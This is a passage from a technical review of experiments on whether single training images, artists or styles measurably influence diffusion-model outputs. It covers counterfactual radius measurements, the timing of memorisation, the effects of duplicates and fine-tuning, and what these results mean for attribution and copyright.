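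None of these experiments tested removing just one image. The smallest removal was 500 images, and GUDA removed whole classes and styles. This matters because unlearning and leave-one-out retraining treat duplicates differently. If the three-point example has two copies of 3, removing one copy slightly lowers the loss on 2.5, while removing both raises it by 6.3. Unlearning 2.5 with the larger push raises the loss on each copy by 0.41, more than on any other point, so both copies rank as the most influential. That ranking is right for choosing a group of images to remove, and probably for an artist whose work appears in the training set several times, but it wrongly predicts the result of leave-one-out retraining.

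## Does any single image matter once the training set is large?

Several experiments suggest that removing one image from a large training set usually makes no visible difference to the generated images. In such cases, even a perfect attribution method would find nothing. But most of these experiments used models that had not yet begun to copy their training data, and a single image can matter much more once copying begins.

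### The counterfactual radius

Dai and Gifford measured how much any single removal can change a picture. They used their coded ensembles, which let them remove a data source by switching off the models that trained on it. For each generated picture $y$, they removed every source $s$ in turn, generated a new version $y_{-s}$ from the same sampling seed, and recorded the largest change:

$$R(y)=\max_s\, d(y,\,y_{-s})$$

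Here $d$ is a distance between pictures, and $R$ is the counterfactual radius. A radius of zero means that the ensemble would make the same picture no matter which single source was removed. Dai and Gifford never removed sources together, so the radius doesn't show what would happen without two of them.

They calculated radii for 23 ensembles:

| Training images | Ensembles | Images in the training set | Removed each time |
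|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 256 to 8,192 | One image |
| Clothing | 6 | 256 to 8,192 | One image |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 4 | 500 or 50,000 | One image |
| Celebrity faces | 4 | About 15,000 or 163,000 | One person's photographs |
| Faces from artworks | 1 | 1,336 | One artist's work |
| Landscape paintings | 1 | 6,414 | One artist's work |
| ArtBench paintings | 1 | 50,000 | One artist's work |

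The average radius fell as the training set grew, following a straight line on logarithmic scales (p < 10⁻⁸). If the line continued to 100 million training images, the radius would be about 7 for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. With colour values that run from 0 to 1, a distance of 7 is a typical change of 0.016 in each of the picture's 196,608 values, or four of the 256 brightness levels on an ordinary screen. Most people would miss that change, and they would also miss the same distance concentrated in one place, where it could turn 16 pixels from black to white.

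This is a long extrapolation. On the logarithmic scale, 100 million images is about as far from the largest training set as that set is from the smallest. Most of the small sets also contain digits or clothing, while the largest contain faces and paintings. Moving a white stroke on a black background produces a large pixel distance, so part of the slope may come from the kind of picture rather than the size of the set. For two of the sets with 50,000 images, Dai and Gifford could test only six pictures from each.

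The trend is much weaker when image-recognition networks measure the distance:

| Measure of distance | P-value for the trend |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.000000009 |
| CLIP | 0.0002 |
| LPIPS, which compares a network's internal activations | 0.02 |
| DINOv2, whole picture | 0.06 |
| DINOv2, most changed patch | 0.14 |

With only 23 ensembles, a p-value of 0.14 doesn't rule out a trend. The last measure is the most sensitive to a single altered detail, so one training image might still change a detail in a picture that otherwise stays the same.

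Ablating a source switches off half the ensemble whether the training set has 256 images or 50,000, so the share of models removed doesn't explain why the radius falls as the set grows. The radius probably falls because models trained on different halves of a larger set are more alike, so it matters less which ones remain. The decline may therefore measure agreement between models more than the influence of one image. A small radius is still convincing evidence that no single source was necessary.

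An ordinary generator may not behave the same way, because it is a single model, without averaging across models. In an ensemble, if some members have memorized an image, averaging their predictions with those of the members that never trained on it moves the result away from a copy.

### Digits that no removal could change

A radius of exactly zero is unlikely when pixels can take any shade of grey. Dai and Gifford therefore trained another ensemble, with 20 models, to draw digits in pure black and white. They sorted 59,984 different training digits at random into 190 groups of about 316 and used each group to train two of the models. They then generated 3,731 digits and removed each group in turn. For 14 of the digits, or 0.4%, no removal changed any pixel.

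Each removal took away hundreds of training digits, so in one way this is a stricter test than removing single images. But random sorting spreads similar digits across many groups. If one of the 14 depended on a dozen nearly identical training digits, each removal would probably have taken out only one or two of them. The low percentage isn't very informative either, since a digit that changed by one pixel didn't count.

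### When resemblance stops predicting dependence

For each picture generated by the 23 ensembles, Dai and Gifford also found the most similar training image. They then ranked all the removals by effect to see where removing that image's source fell. In small training sets, the most similar image tended to rank high. As the sets grew, its rank became almost random. In the ensemble trained on 8,192 digits, some generated digits had very close matches in the training set, and removing those matches made no visible difference.

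There are two possible reasons for the random ranks. Other training images may replace the similar one, so that it has no special influence. Or its influence may be too small to detect against the disturbance from losing half the ensemble. The ranks can't distinguish these explanations. The examples with no visible change are better evidence, because they show that both the influence and the disturbance were small.

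### Models that share no training images

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) used pairs of networks instead of ensembles. They removed duplicates from a collection of celebrity photographs and trained the two networks in each pair on non-overlapping sets of the remaining photographs. Both networks then generated a picture from the same noise.

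| Photographs per network | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Each network nearly reproduces one of its own photographs |
| 1,000 | Each picture resembles a training photograph, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Both networks make nearly the same picture, which doesn't resemble their training photographs |

If replacing all 100,000 photographs barely changes the picture, replacing one should normally change it even less. If the effects of single replacements add up and have random signs, replacing all $N$ photographs typically has $\sqrt{N}$ times the effect of replacing one. For 100,000 photographs, a single replacement would then have about 1/316 of the effect of replacing them all.

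That figure describes a typical photograph, and an unusual one could matter far more. Using celebrity portraits also makes similar results more likely, because any 100,000 of them contain nearly everything that another 100,000 do. Models trained on two halves of a more varied collection would probably differ on subjects that appear in only one half.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, when the training set was large enough, the ranking of generated pictures by probability also stayed nearly the same whichever half of the data they left out. The same was true of rankings by the denoising loss and by the lower bound on the log-probability. Attribution methods try to predict the small differences that remain when they are tested with random halves.

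Models trained on small, separate sets of images can also agree in this way early in training. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained two models on separate sets of only 2,048 faces and compared them throughout training. At first, the models turned the same noise into nearly identical faces. Later they diverged, and each model's pictures looked more and more like its own training photographs. Scarvelis and Solomon conclude from these experiments that a model becomes more sensitive to changes in its training set the longer it trains.

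### When memorisation begins

Favero and colleagues timed this change using models with about 500 million parameters, trained on between 2,048 and 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. At regular intervals, they generated 32,768 pictures and counted the copies. A picture counted as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest. (This rule misses copies of duplicated images, because the two nearest images are then about equally close.)

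Early in training, the loss fell on both the training images and a separate set of test images. Then the two losses separated, and copies began to appear. The number of steps before the losses separated was roughly proportional to the number of training images. After 262,144 steps, copies made up 1% of the pictures from the model with the largest training set and 100% of those from the models with smaller training sets. When Favero and colleagues stopped training on 16,384 images at the point of separation, the model made no copies and its picture quality was at its best.

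Their explanation is that, to reproduce a training image, a model has to learn a score that, at low noise, moves slightly noisy versions of the image straight back towards it. This small part of the score is specific to one image, which contributes only $1/N$ of the training loss. Features that many images share produce a much stronger signal, so the model learns them first. Favero and colleagues support this by proving that, in kernel regression, a simpler kind of model, the time needed to learn the image-specific parts grows at least in proportion to $N$.

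If the number of training steps before memorisation is proportional to the number of images when the batch size is fixed, memorisation should begin once the model has seen each image a certain number of times. Doubling the batch size should then halve the number of steps. Marion and Wu (2026) found this in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, where they varied both the batch size and the training set.

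*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) distinguishes the point in training when a model starts to copy its training images from the earlier point when it starts to make good pictures. The interval between the two grows with the training set, so developers who train a generator on a large set have plenty of time to stop training before it copies.

Marion and Wu think this largely explains why large generators seldom copy. A rough calculation supports them. Sule and colleagues saw memorisation begin after about 100,000 steps in a model trained on 10,240 small grey photographs of faces. At that rate, a model trained on a billion images would begin to memorise after about ten billion steps. Batches 100 times as large would reduce that to 100 million, but diffusion models usually train for hundreds of thousands of steps.

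However, larger models memorise sooner. Marion and Wu saw this in models with 3 million to 201 million parameters. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), larger models also continued to memorise at training-set sizes where smaller ones had stopped. Commercial generators are much larger than most of these models, and Marion and Wu acknowledge that their findings may not all carry over. I doubt that model size could make up for a several-hundredfold difference in training time, but no experiment here tests that directly.

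### Exceptions in a large generator

The most likely exception is fine-tuning, where someone trains a finished generator further on a small set of new pictures. Favero and colleagues found the same linear relationship when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on small sets of captioned images. The size of the new set determines when copying begins, regardless of how many images the generator was trained on before. So an artist whose pictures make up a large share of a fine-tuning set has a much better chance of finding that removing them changes the output than one whose pictures were among the billion in the original training set.

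Duplicates are another exception. Sule and colleagues cite several earlier studies that attribute copying to duplicated training images. If memorisation depends on how often the model has trained on an image, an image that occurs 100 times might reach the threshold after a hundredth of the usual training. But removing one of the 100 copies would have almost no effect.

Sule and colleagues prove a limit on removal effects that makes this more precise. Let $\bar\Delta_i$ be the expected effect of removing image $i$ on the loss for that same image. If $d$ is the distance from image $i$ to any other training image $j$, then

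$$|\bar\Delta_i|\le C+d\left(\gamma+\frac{3\kappa d}{2}+\frac{2\rho d^2}{3}\right)$$

$C$ is the difference between the original model's loss on image $i$ and the reduced model's loss on image $j$. $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ describe the slope and curvature of the loss as the image itself changes, and $\rho$ limits how quickly that curvature can vary. If a near-duplicate remains in the training set, $d$ is close to zero and only $C$ is left. $C$ is also small if both models have learned their training images well.

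The formula is less useful for explaining why effects shrink in large training sets without duplicates. Adding images brings the nearest neighbour closer only slowly. If photographs vary in 30 independent ways, for example, a training set 1,000 times as large brings the nearest neighbour about 20% closer.

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that, in artificial data built from random rules, the training examples that the rules made most probable appeared in the output earlier than rare ones. None of the training examples were duplicates. This isn't quite evidence that the output depended on those particular examples, because a model that had learned only the rules would also be more likely to produce them by chance. Training with and without each example would show how much of the pattern is memorisation.

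Measuring the curvature of the loss is a quick way to check whether a model as a whole has begun to memorise, and it doesn't require generating images. Sule and colleagues found that the average curvature around test images separated from the curvature around training images at about the time copying accelerated. However, the curvature around a single image did not predict how often the model would copy it, so the check doesn't identify which images are memorised.

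### An image, an artist or a style

Dai and Gifford conclude from their results that leave-one-out analysis loses its basis for models trained on large datasets, so researchers need a different approach. They also suggest that pictures attributable to no single source may "circumvent existing copyright standards", because a model can generate them without access to any particular item in its training data. They don't apply this argument to a particular case, and whether a court would accept it depends partly on what counts as access.

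A more basic objection is that a picture can depend on a group of training images without depending on any one of them. Similarly, a candidate who wins an election by a thousand votes needed votes to win, even though no single vote changed the result. Serrà and colleagues provide evidence of such group dependence. Removing a random 40% of the training data changed their pictures little, but removing images selected by their unlearning method changed them far more.

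This suggests asking whether an artist's whole portfolio matters, as Murata and colleagues do. Besides artists and invented characters, they tested their separate components on door designs and cabinet legs, where the generator fills in a missing part of a picture. In both tests, removing a source mainly changed the pictures that had relied on it. But each source had its own component, so a billion other images weren't also shaping the same parameters. The result doesn't show that a portfolio would matter as much in an ordinary generator.

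Even a whole portfolio may be too small for its removal to matter. In seven of Dai and Gifford's 23 ensembles, each removal took out everything by one artist or every photograph of one celebrity, and these ensembles are part of the same declining trend. The ArtBench ensemble had about 24 paintings per artist. In their 2026 paper, some pictures barely changed even without any work by the artist whose painting matched them best. An artist's share of the training set is smaller in a commercial generator, where 200 paintings among a billion images are the same share as one painting among five million.

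A style can keep its share of the training set as the set grows, because new pictures in that style are added too. Removing the whole style is therefore more likely to have a visible effect than removing a single image. But that effect comes from the work of everyone who used the style, so an artist who wants credit or payment would still need some way to divide it among them.

Prompts might make it workable to measure the influence of a smaller set of images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks and Dai and Gifford's ensembles take no prompt, so every training image can affect every picture. But when a prompt names an obscure artist, perhaps only a few dozen training captions contain that name, and those images could greatly affect the result even in a training set of a billion. Testing this would require retraining a large text-to-image model on its original training data without those images,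 and none of these experiments did that.
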